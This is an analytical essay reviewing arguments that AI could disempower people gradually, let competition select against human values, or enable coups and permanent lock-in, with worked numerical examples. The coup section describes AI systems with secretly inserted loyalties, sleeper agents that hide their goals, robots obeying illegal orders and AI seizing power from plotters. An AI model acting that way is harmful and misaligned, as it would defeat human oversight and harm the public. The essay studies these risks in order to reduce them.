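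Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless include some premises about speed. They expect regulation to fall behind AI and raise a similar concern about the pace of cultural change. These premises help explain why people might not intervene while governments still depended on them. The argument that the final arrangement would be bad doesn't need these premises, because a legislature that kept up perfectly with AI could still write rules to benefit the companies that funded the state.

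Speed could also matter because people might use the bargaining power they still have to build institutions that protect them after they lose it. If they would manage this over a century but not over a decade, speed determines which end state they reach, and that version of the argument rests on both speed and end state. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore best classed as an end-state argument with an optional speed premise. Rapid change makes the bad outcome more likely, but slower change would not by itself make the outcome good.

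### Could AI represent everyone's interests?

One objection is that AI could help people keep their influence. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, imagines that everyone has a capable AI representative aligned with them. It would invest their money as skilfully as anyone else's, and warn them if voters were about to lose control of a government or if shareholders were about to lose control of a company. To make this possible, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outsiders adapt their models, so that many firms could compete to serve users faithfully. He expects some people would keep power in any case, since those who run organisations have a strong incentive to avoid losing control of them.

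Kulveit replies in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and corporations would have representatives too, and could afford better ones. At present, a person who argues with a large company is arguing with other people, and can sometimes outwit them. A cheap personal model would probably lose to a company's best one. The company's systems could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal representatives would serve people with different aims. Kulveit thinks representatives would help somewhat, but concludes that people also need something like a state that is aligned with empowering its citizens.

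The two sides of this exchange are partly discussing different outcomes. Greenblatt doubts that all humans would lose power, but finds it quite plausible that a small group would end up with much more of it. An ordinary citizen might see little difference between the two. His objection is therefore stronger against the claim that humanity as a whole loses control than against the claim that most people do.

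Good advice might also go unused. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, one participant proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that follows unwise people's preferences won't supply the wisdom they lack. For example, an assistant may respect its user's preference not to think about a distant problem. Another participant answers that such people would lose some influence once, while those who listened to advice would keep theirs. This answer is more reassuring if many people listen.

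Timing is also a problem. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that weak AI representatives would not help ordinary people much against well-staffed companies and governments, and that strong ones would arrive only once AI could replace most workers. By then a worker with no savings would have nothing to bargain with. Greenblatt also suggests making the public more aware of the problem so that people negotiate while they still have power. He thinks AI may advance too fast for this to work well, though it would be more useful in the slow scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

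### Would property rights protect people?

Another objection is that people would still own the machines. Shareholders would be entitled to the profits however little their labour was worth, and an AI system could manage a company without owning it.

Kulveit and colleagues regard property rights as weak protection. These rights protect people only as far as courts and police are willing to enforce them, and under the fifth claim that willingness could weaken too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a more drastic case, in which sufficiently capable AI disregards human property rights and takes all physical capital. Taxes and benefits would then be irrelevant. That outcome is closer to an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment, and it requires AI systems willing to break the law.

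Even secure property rights would protect only people who own something, and they wouldn't prevent relative disempowerment. For example, people might own half of all capital and organisations outside effective human control the other half, with all capital earning 10% a year. If the organisations reinvested everything and people spent half of what they earned, then after 50 years people would be more than eleven times richer but own only about 9% of the total. At a 1% return, the same shift would take about 470 years. People could prevent it by taxing the organisations or spending less, so the outcome again depends on whether they keep enough political power to do so.

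### Would voters act in time?

Perhaps the most natural reply is that a slow process gives people time to stop it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate structure for AI agents, takes this view. It argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies for most forms of disempowerment will be political.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives this objection a sociological basis. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In both accounts, every feedback makes the danger worse. Real societies also have feedbacks that slow change, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. If they expect damage, they may even act before it occurs.

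Opposition could greatly reduce the loss of influence. In the earlier example with strong links, people lost all 100 points of influence in each system. If they win back 0.3 points for every point they lose, the loss in each system is only 25 points, because 25 = 10 + (0.9 × 25) − (0.3 × 25). But this assumes that people can push back just as hard after losing influence as before, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Jedlička shows that their scenario is incomplete, but not that opposition would succeed.

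A slow decline in human influence helps only if people notice it while they can still reverse it. Suppose influence starts at 100 and falls by 5 points a year. If people notice the decline when it reaches 60 and can reverse it until it reaches 40, they have four years to act. At a tenth of the speed, they have forty years. But if they notice only at 30, they are too late at either speed.

People would probably notice the loss of influence late. The first companies and politicians to rely on AI would mostly do well, as 80,000 Hours points out, and competitors would copy them. If incomes rose at the same time, there might be no obvious harm to protest against. A very slow loss could be harder to notice than a moderately fast one, because each generation would regard the influence it grew up with as normal.

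People could also lose the power to reverse the loss early. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a chain in which people delegate more because they are less efficient than AI, their own abilities decline from disuse, and resistance becomes harder. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI's advice, after which the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has the legal authority to overrule the AI, but doing so has become very expensive.

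Still, humans might regain lost influence. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that disempowerment is permanent only if humans lose influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI doesn't establish the second condition. Kulveit and colleagues make a plausible case that recovery would become harder, but their claim that it would become impossible is the least certain part of their argument.

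### What the proposed measures would change

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track human and AI influence over the economy, culture and politics. Useful figures might include the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or how often officials successfully overrule an AI recommendation. Tracking alone does not change the end state or how fast society approaches it, but it might let people recognise the problem while they still have enough influence to act. It is probably worth doing first, because it is cheap and most other measures depend on it.

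Limits on delegation, such as a rule that a human must approve certain decisions, mostly delay the end state. Every organisation bound by such a limit has a reason to want it relaxed, and a country that keeps the limit may lose business to one that doesn't. Approval can also become a formality when the official can't follow the AI's reasoning. A permanent limit that covered all major competitors would change the end state, but it would have to withstand the pressures that made it necessary. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measures they propose are only stopgaps.

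They also propose progressive taxes on revenue from AI. These could prevent absolute disempowerment as long as governments chose to spend the money on their citizens. But they would make the state depend more on AI companies and less on workers, which is the first step in the argument that people lose representation when the state no longer needs their taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that legislators must pass such taxes before governments lose all incentive to do so. Passing them early is easier, but a later government could still repeal them.

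In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine prefer to keep people economically relevant, so that powerful actors still need them. If some human contribution stays valuable indefinitely, this approach changes the end state by preserving the original incentive. If AI eventually does everything better, the approach only delays the loss of influence. Greenblatt doubts that the delay would be long, because companies already have strong incentives to make people more productive with AI, and speeding up that work could also speed up AI development.

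Stronger democratic institutions are the most promising of the measures because they could give citizens power that doesn't depend on their work. A pensioner's vote, for example, counts as much as a worker's. But this would change the end state only if officials still had to obey election results when the army, the police and the civil service were largely automated. Citizens would need a practical way to remove a government that refused to leave, which faster consultations and better-informed voters would not provide. One option would be to divide control of automated forces between bodies that no single leader commands.

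Finally, Kulveit and colleagues call for research on how to align whole societies of interacting people, institutions and AI systems. Success would by definition change the end state, but nobody has designed a way to do it. After a workshop on the subject in July 2025, co-author David Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that no one had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI.

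## Competition that selects against human values

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about people losing influence to AI. An older argument applies to competitors of any kind, including people, companies, states and machines. Those that put the most into growth and survival end up with most of the resources. Leisure, art, kindness to the weak and perhaps even consciousness use resources that could go into growth, so competitors that care about such things fall behind those that don't. This could happen even if every AI system had exactly the goals its owner wanted. None of the premises is about speed, so this is the purest end-state argument about AI.

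### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that evolution's record of producing better forms of life is weak evidence that it will continue to do so. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to wonder about this record would still live on a planet where it survived. Even a reliable trend towards more complex life might stop producing anything valuable.

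He describes two futures in which that happens. Both involve uploads, computer emulations of individual human brains that could copy themselves as easily as any other program.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads stop doing their own thinking because specialists do it better. They pay one outside module to do arithmetic, another to put their thoughts into words and eventually another to run their personal lives. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The economy could end up full of intricate, highly intelligent systems, none of them conscious. Bostrom objects that nobody would be left to enjoy the wealth, though he doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans.

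In the other future, the workers are conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Those who take time off for friends, games or music produce less and make fewer copies of themselves.

Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a way of showing off, like the peacock's tail. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need, and an auditor could confirm an upload's abilities with fewer resources than any flamboyant display would take. The displays that did survive might be worthless in themselves, like the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed vast amounts of wealth in public.

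Humans have avoided this outcome because their desires don't match what would now maximise reproduction. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. But if technology and society stayed as they are now, Bostrom expects that people would slowly evolve a stronger wish for children or an aversion to birth control. This argument clearly rests on the end state, since selection would continue after all other change had stopped. Living standards have risen partly because people reproduce slowly and have fewer children than they could. Uploads or AI systems might double in number within days, and average income would then fall close to subsistence unless somebody limited copying.

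Bostrom doesn't predict either future. He claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will avoid them.

### Growing at 10% or 9%

A small difference in growth is enough for the argument. Suppose one group reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while another spends a little on things it enjoys and grows by 9%. Each starts with half of all resources. After t years, the slower group's resources as a fraction of the faster group's are

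(1.09 / 1.10)^t

At these growth rates, the slower group holds 1% of the total after about 503 years, when its holdings are 1/99 of the faster group's.

| Faster group | Slower group | Time for the slower group to fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 9% a year | 503 years |
| 1% a year | 0.9% a year | about 4,640 years |
| 10% a year | 5% a year | 99 years |
| Doubles every 10 days | Doubles every 11 days | 2 years |

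Cutting both rates to a tenth makes the decline take a little over nine times as long, but the slower group still ends up with 1%, so the argument still holds under a slowdown.

Growth would hit physical limits well before then, though. After 503 years at 9%, the slower group would have about 7 billion billion times what it started with. What happens at the limits depends on whether the groups can take resources from each other. If each group keeps what it has, their shares stop changing. For example, if free resources run out after 100 years, when the faster group is about 14,000 times its original size, the slower group permanently keeps 29% of the total. If both groups grow at a tenth of the rate, the same expansion takes 958 years and leaves the slower group with 28%. The final division therefore depends on how much room there is to grow and hardly at all on the pace. If the faster group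 can instead take the slower group's resources, the slower group's share keeps falling.

Bostrom thinks it would be a disaster even if the slower group survived with a small and shrinking share, because its rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to something worthwhile. That is a moral judgment about lost opportunities that not everyone will share. A group with 1% of a vastly larger total would be far richer than anyone is today.

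### Agents that only want to grow

In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith assumed that developers had learned to give AI systems whatever values they liked, and asked whether good values would still lose. According to the notes in Schaeffer (2025), *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, he distinguished two problems that need different remedies. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off, as in an arms race. All sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to reach an agreement. In the second, good values are themselves a competitive disadvantage, and the agents who benefit from that have no reason to reach an agreement.

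Carlsmith's extreme example is "locusts", agents that want only to turn resources into more of themselves as fast as possible. Most agents want resources for some further purpose, so they lose something by wasting them. But locusts would burn up most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and they would have no interest in a deal to slow down and share the resources saved.

One reply is that good agents can copy whatever works. Carlsmith discusses this idea, which comes from Christiano, as the "strategy-stealing assumption". An AI system that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips could gather resources in the same way for a very long time and differ only in what they finally made. In the growth example, the slower group could stop spending and grow at 10% as well. It would then keep its half of the total, and after 100 years it would have about 13,800 times its original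 resources to spend, compared with about 5,500 times if it had gone on spending.

This is a good reply if the race ends. If it doesn't, any agent that starts spending begins to fall behind, so there is never a good time to start. Some things that put an agent at a disadvantage also can't be postponed. Biological humans need food and protection throughout the race. An agent that refuses to lie or exploit others has to do so during the race, and one that stops to consider whether its plan is right may lose to one that doesn't. After centuries of saving, agents might also come to value growth for its own sake.

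Carlsmith concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. He was less sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and perhaps any mind that understands itself and the world that well is conscious. He still thought the risk too great to leave competition unrestricted.

### The conditions for selection

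Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can occur outside biology because it requires only agents that vary, pass on their traits and succeed to different degrees because of those traits. Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armies will create these conditions among AI systems, and that the systems that spread will tend to be selfish.

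Selection could act on software agents even though a program can check that each copy is identical to the original. If the agents differ at the start, exact copying preserves the traits that made some of them succeed. Bostrom thinks some people alive today would happily give up leisure and copy themselves endlessly if they could. New differences would also appear as agents learned, improved themselves or exchanged parts. To prevent this, a society might have to ban experiments and never reorganise itself, which Bostrom regards as undesirable in itself. The argument is weaker if a few developers build nearly all powerful systems and give them the same values, because there would then be little variation for selection to act on.

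The premise that good values are a competitive disadvantage is more doubtful. Competition has often favoured them, and Forethought describes non-coercive competition as a major force for human progress. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026), the transcript of a December 2025 talk, makes the fullest case. It uses the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Improving any one ability brings diminishing returns and uses energy that could go to other abilities. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it.

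In the growth example, this would mean the gap between the groups isn't fixed. If the slower group's handicap shrinks as its share of resources falls, and disappears when that share reaches 20%, the share stays at 20% indefinitely.

Diversity alone wouldn't preserve anything good, since parasites are diverse too. Millidge therefore also argues that a group whose members help each other beats individuals who fight. Affection and friendship make people better at cooperating, and anger deters cheats. On this account, competition produced these values in humans and many other animals, and might produce something similar among AI systems.

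Competition would favour recognisably human values only under certain conditions. Millidge's list includes agents with roughly equal power, repeated dealings, good memories and limited computing power. AI systems could have better memories than people, and might even be able to read each other's thoughts, which would help them cooperate. But a system that could always calculate whether stealing would benefit it would not need a general rule against stealing, and two systems that could merge into one would not need to trade. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the LessWrong version of the talk, objects that competition after AGI will not favour affection, play and democracy. A system that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself to go after still more chips. An agent can also cooperate for purely strategic reasons, without caring about anyone.

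I think readers can accept most of Millidge's case and still worry about people. Competition rewards agents for cooperating when they have something to offer each other, but it gives them much less reason to be kind to those with nothing to offer, who might include most humans under full automation.

### Rival states and their citizens

Governments compete too, and how they treat their citizens affects how well they do. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe develop this idea in *Anarchy as Architect*, published in International Studies Quarterly (2024). Schaeffer's notes on MacInnes's July 2025 talk give the steps:

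1. A society's institutions affect the wellbeing of the people who live under them.
2. They also affect how well the society competes.
3. Institutions therefore undergo a kind of natural selection.
4. If the competition is intense enough, a harmless-looking technology can reduce wellbeing by giving an advantage to institutions that neglect it.

The last step could work as in this example, which uses invented numbers. Two states each produce 100 units a year. The first spends 20 on schools and hospitals, and its healthier, better-trained workers produce an extra 30, so it has 110 left for its army and everything else. Its rival spends nothing on schools or hospitals and has 100. Then both acquire machines that add 50 units and need few skilled workers, so schools and hospitals now add only 5. The first state has 135 left and its rival has 150. Both are richer, but the rival now has more, and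 the first state has to cut its spending on schools and hospitals or risk defeat. In the words of the 2024 article, as Kulveit and colleagues quote it, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The first two steps are close to truisms. The argument depends on how strong the competition is and on whether the institutions that win are bad for people, and both vary with the technology. In the example, the same competitive pressure favoured generosity before the machines arrived and neglect afterwards.

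Liam Patell, of the research group GovAI, replied to MacInnes at the same event. He used evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies spread when successful ones multiply, to argue that competition does not always erode welfare. If only two states compete, for example, there can be an equilibrium in which both maintain welfare.

Having only a small number of states might help because two states can watch each other closely, and each knows that if it cuts welfare to build up its army, the other will do the same and cancel out the gain. With more states, it is more likely that at least one will break the arrangement. If each state has a 95% chance of keeping to it for ten years, the chance that all of them do is about 90% with two states and only 60% with ten.

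Patell's result weakens the claim that competition between states must end badly. But a good equilibrium can exist alongside a bad one in which both states neglect their citizens, and nothing guarantees that the states will reach the good one. There might also be more than two competitors, since companies and AI systems could compete with the states.

### Three workshops on stable outcomes

Carlsmith, MacInnes and Patell all spoke at a workshop on post-AGI civilizational equilibria on 14 July 2025. One question in its announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, was "which positive equilibria are stable, if any". The participants didn't settle on one. Duvenaud, one of the organisers, told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". He worried that the event might backfire by making it seem that experts were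 calmly handling the situation.

Ngo expects future beings to differ enormously in power and intelligence, and he suggested the relationship between parents and children as a model for how they could live together well. Parents care for their children partly because selection favored it, since children carry their parents' genes. Powerful AI systems would have no comparable reason to look after people, so someone would have to design that care into them and protect it from competition.

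Participants at a second workshop, in San Diego in December 2025, also found no good answer, but they began to agree on useful ways to approach the problem. The third took place in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, still listed the question of whether any equilibria "preserve non-competitive human values". The programme included Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future" and a talk by Seb Krier on bargaining at scale.

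A few short meetings are weak evidence that no good equilibrium exists, though they are better evidence that nobody has worked one out in detail. Duvenaud said he wished the organisers had pressed speakers at the first workshop for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones.

### Changing what competition rewards

A slowdown by itself only delays the outcome of this selection. A remedy has to change which agents succeed or which ones compete at all.

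Enforceable agreements are the natural remedy where competition hurts everyone, and AI might make them easier to enforce. Bostrom speculates that advanced agents could use mind-scanning to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. Even in a general war over resources, agents with good values could then bargain for a place in the winning coalition and be safe afterwards. Locusts would not want to sign an agreement that limited growth, so the others would have to impose it on them.

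Taxing harmful ways of life and subsidising better ones is cheaper than banning the harmful ones. In the growth example, the faster group could hand over 0.5 units in the first year for every 100 it started with. Both groups would then grow by 9.5%, and the slower one would keep its half. Bostrom proposes a similar scheme for his uploads, in which a tax on outsourced thinking would subsidise minds that still enjoy life.

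But a country with such a tax grows more slowly than one without it. If it grew at 9.5% a year and its rival at 10%, its share of their combined total would fall from half to 1% in about a thousand years. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. A treaty that covered every serious competitor and never lapsed would therefore count as a singleton. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could also become oppressive and permanent.

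Limits on replication would address the cause more directly, but a few evaders could defeat them. Suppose the agents that obey a limit increase in number by 3% a year, while one agent in 100,000 evades it and its line of copies doubles every year. The evaders and their copies would make up half the population in just over 17 years. Enforcers would have to stop them early, perhaps by controlling access to the chips they run on.

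Developers can also influence which agents compete. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the nonprofit research lab Transluce, proposed at the July workshop that people create large collections of examples of AI systems behaving well, so that future models learn from them. Millidge argues that if most AI systems have decent values, they will have strong reasons to band together against the few that don't. That is plausible as long as no single system is stronger than all the others combined.

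Secure property would let people with good values live as they liked on a small share of the total. That might be enough for anyone untroubled by the lost opportunities, but Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not protect good values. More productive rivals could steal property, or influence governments to take it. Owners' values could drift, or their heirs could want something else. And even if many people want good lives to continue in the distant future, each may leave it to the others to pay for this. Property rights also don't yet cover most of the universe, so whoever grows fastest might claim nearly all of it.

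Whether competition selects against human values depends largely on whether defence takes fewer resources than attack. If it does, a small group can hold on to what it has however large its rivals become. Otherwise it has to keep up with their weapons, and any resources it uses to live well make it easier to conquer.

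## Seizure of power and permanent lock-in

One argument about AI is that a small group could use it to take control of a country, or of the world, and never lose it. The result would be lock-in, a state of the world that lasts for a very long time because nothing inside it can change it. If defence took few resources, it would protect a dictator as well as a peaceful minority.

Seizing power is easier when AI advances quickly, because whoever controls the best systems gets further ahead of anyone who might stop them. Keeping power depends on what AI can do, however long it took to develop. The argument therefore rests on both the speed of change and the state in which it ends. Slower change might prevent a seizure, but once a group had taken power, stopping all further change would only help the group keep it.

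### Replacing the people who could refuse

Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. The report concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. A head of state is often the formal commander of the army and could insist that its robots follow his orders. If designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority, the robots may carry out an illegal order. Robots would not have to make up the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

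AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Suppose the head of an AI company replaces its engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, some of which eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to discover. Inserting it also took a lot of technical work, which a developer's coworkers would probably notice. AI that did the research itself could remove both difficulties.

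Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems. They might hack the army's robots, or build weapons in automated factories with no workers to report them. They could also use AI to plan a more traditional takeover, by improving their propaganda and finding loopholes in the constitution. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one company could run the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers.

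Slower progress would not help equally against all three routes to seizing power. A president could end up with a robot army that obeys only him whether it took five years or fifty to replace the soldiers, although fifty years would give courts and legislators more chances to object. Hidden loyalties are most dangerous when a developer's methods are far ahead of its auditors'. The danger from exclusive access depends most on speed, because such access matters only if the best systems are much better than everyone else's, and fast progress can widen that gap.

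Plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. If the systems had hidden goals, a coup might succeed at first and then end with the systems in charge.

### How a short lead becomes a large one

Suppose one company is always four months ahead of its closest rival. Suppose also that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it does now. The leader's advantage is then

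advantage = 10^(pace × lead in years)

where a pace of 1 means today's rate of progress.

| Pace of progress | Progress in four months, measured at today's pace | Leader's advantage in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's | 12 days | 1.08 times |
| Today's | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| Three times today's | 1 year | 10 times |
| Nine times today's | 3 years | 1,000 times |

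The bottom row matches a forecast by Davidson, who gives a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years of progress at recent rates in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the difference between GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and ChatGPT. A company with ChatGPT would have little to fear from a rival with GPT-2.

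The example assumes that the rival stays four months behind however fast AI progresses. That is reasonable if the delay has a fixed length, as when the rival has to wait for the leader to release its model. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. But if the rival is behind because it has to repeat a certain amount of research, slower progress lengthens the delay and the gap in ability stays the same.

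A lead can also grow or shrink. A leader could extend its lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their work. But rivals might catch up by stealing models, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. In one dataset of the most expensive models, the number of groups that had trained one rose from four before 2020 to more than twenty afterwards. Davidson and colleagues still expect fewer leading projects in future, because costs are rising, AI research may accelerate and governments may merge projects. If they are wrong, exclusive access becomes much less likely, though executives could still keep the best systems from their own staff.

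### Whose values would prevail

A coup could be a catastrophe for most people even if its leader meant well. AI Impacts lists this as the argument from human non-alignment, in which people who agree on present policy would build very different worlds if AI gave them the power. This is an end-state argument because they would still disagree after everything had settled.

AI Impacts records the objection that human values may be fairly similar, possibly after extensive reflection. But dictators don't have to reflect on their values. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill notes that moral progress often depends on open debate, and that a dictator never has to hear an opposing view. He also expects people who seize power to be more sadistic and narcissistic than average.

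A second objection is that the argument applies to anything that gives people more power, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. This objection is strong if AI empowers people roughly equally, as cheap electricity did in many countries, but weak if AI empowers a few people and frees them from needing everyone else.

Rule by a single person or group would also remove the chance to compromise. Suppose half of humanity cares mainly about wilderness on Earth and the other half about settling other planets. If both halves have some power, each can get nearly everything it wants. A ruler from either half could ignore what the other wants.

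### Preserving a goal for a million years

Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Elizabeth I succeeded her in 1558 and outlawed the Mass the following year. MacAskill cites both queens as evidence that rulers commonly try to entrench their beliefs, but their reigns also show that a ruler's death can easily undo the attempt.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could remove this limit by making it possible to preserve detailed goals exactly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

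Preserving the goals is the easier part, because errors in one digital copy can be corrected from the others. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between 0 and 1 each year. After a million years, about 43% of the bits in a single unrepaired copy would be wrong, which is close to random. If nine copies are instead compared every year, and any bit that disagrees with the majority is corrected, an error survives only if the same bit flips in at least five copies in the same year. The probability of that is about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸. For a file of a trillion bits, the chance of one such error in a billion years is about 1 in 8 million. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so they would have to be kept in different places.

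Somebody also has to apply the stored goals, and human successors tend to reinterpret them. In the scheme that MacAskill summarises, a dominant power would:

1. train an AGI to understand a constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal;
2. let that AGI run the country, or build police and military systems that obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes;
3. store copies of the AGI in several places;
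4. reload the original from time to time, to check that the systems now in charge have kept their goals while learning new things.

The last step deals with drift. It is as if judges could ask the people who wrote a constitution about each new case, centuries after their deaths.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that lock-in is feasible, not that anyone will do it. Their strongest conclusion also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution to maintain it and give that institution the means to defend itself.

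The scheme also requires a reliable way to give an AI the intended goals, because checks against the original would preserve any mistake in it. The AI would also have to handle cases that the constitution's writers never imagined. Davidson and colleagues discuss a similar problem in writing rules for AI and find no fully safe answer. An AI that follows the private intentions of whoever wrote the rules gives that person too much power, and one that always defers to a committee would let the committee stage a coup. If the AI interprets the text by itself, it may act on a loophole that nobody noticed. A locked-in regime might therefore turn out differently from what its founders intended, but that is little reason to expect it to end.

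### From ten years in power to permanent power

Rulers might be able to stay in power even without an AGI constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin living indefinitely as a digital copy, with further copies of him filling the Politburo, the police and the army. Rulers could also choose the preferences of later generations, most of whom would probably be AI systems. Such a regime would need little surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely support it.

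MacAskill argues that a future regime could last unchanged even though no empire or ideology has done so yet. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot, but the comparison shows only that past change doesn't guarantee future change. He gives better evidence by listing things that have brought regimes down and that advanced technology might eliminate: the deaths of rulers, mistakes, rebellions, natural disasters, disruptive inventions and foreign rivals. A regime that eliminated all but one of these could still fall to the one that remained.

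A government could make its power permanent without eliminating every threat to it at the start. If it were secure for ten years, it could use that time to become secure for another twenty, and those twenty to become secure for forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether such a regime becomes permanent depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk starts at 5% a year. If it stays there, the regime has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. If the risk halves every ten years, the regime has about a 36% chance of never losing power. If the risk falls more slowly, to half its initial level in the second decade, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the regime has about a 7% chance of lasting a thousand years and is almost certain to lose power eventually, even though the risk keeps falling.

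Slower AI progress would delay the tools for seizing power and keeping it permanently, but would not make them less effective. It might even help a new regime, which would have fewer disruptive inventions to deal with at once.

### Early choices that settle later ones

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path dependence" to "lock-in", because "lock-in" suggests that nobody is able to change anything. A ruler who could change course but never wants to would have much the same effect as one who couldn't. An event counts as persistently path-dependent if it could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and they predictably make that future better or worse.

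A country such as the United States or China might become dominant after developing superintelligence. Its system of government could later change a great deal, yet its early victory might still affect the far future.

Early choices matter most when they rule out later ones. If whoever settles a star system first can hold it against any attacker, the first division of the stars would shape every later one, because people could trade or give away only what they already had. MacAskill estimates that small spacecraft could reach every star system in the Milky Way using no more energy than the sun produces in minutes or hours. The division might therefore take place soon after an intelligence explosion, under rules that nobody had thought about for long.

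He expects events this century to settle about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain after 2100. The estimate is a personal judgment and isn't based on a calculation.

### Too much stability or too little

The argument from lock-in describes a state in which nobody can change anything. This danger needs different conditions from the one in the argument from competition, where nobody can stop selection from eroding what people value.

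| Conditions | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Several rivals, and attack is easier than defence | Competition continues and no regime is safe |
| Several rivals, and defence is easier than attack | A race for unclaimed resources, after which each rival keeps its share |
| One dominant power | Lock-in, if that power can also prevent rebellion and drift |

The two dangers could occur one after the other. Competition might first favor the most ruthless power, which could then defeat the others and make its values permanent. A country could also lock in its own regime while it still had rivals, but the regime would last only if the country kept its share of world power. If strict enforcement made the country less inventive, a more flexible rival might overtake it.

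Reducing the danger from selection can increase the danger of lock-in, and vice versa. Bostrom proposes a singleton to control selection, but it would have no outside rivals, which is one of the main conditions for lock-in. Keeping several independent powers makes lock-in harder but lets competition continue. If defence took few resources, several powers might coexist without either danger, but only if people could accept the original division between them for a very long time.

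### Making seizure harder

In the formula, the leader's advantage depends only on the pace of progress multiplied by the lead, so sharing systems sooner can reduce the advantage as much as slowing progress. At nine times today's pace, cutting the lead from four months to one reduces the advantage from 1,000 times to 5.6 times. Slowing progress to 2.25 times today's pace, with the same four-month lead, would have the same effect.

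Access to some AI capabilities should be restricted because they would help terrorists. Davidson and colleagues would share strategic advice widely, but give hacking abilities first to those who protect critical systems. They would have several government bodies oversee weapons design. A single central project would make exclusive access more likely, which is a drawback of some plans to pause AI.

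Outsiders also need to know what happens inside AI companies, because plotters could use a system that the company never releases. Companies could report what their internal systems can do and who uses them, and keep records for later review. They could also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would reveal any later tampering but not a loyalty that someone inserted during training, so auditors would need to examine the training data and code too.

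Rules could require AI systems to refuse requests to help with a coup or insert hidden loyalties into other systems. Armies could buy from several suppliers and ensure no one person commands enough robots to take over. A rule that AI must obey the law is useful but incomplete, because a ruler who controls the legislature and the courts can make his orders legal.

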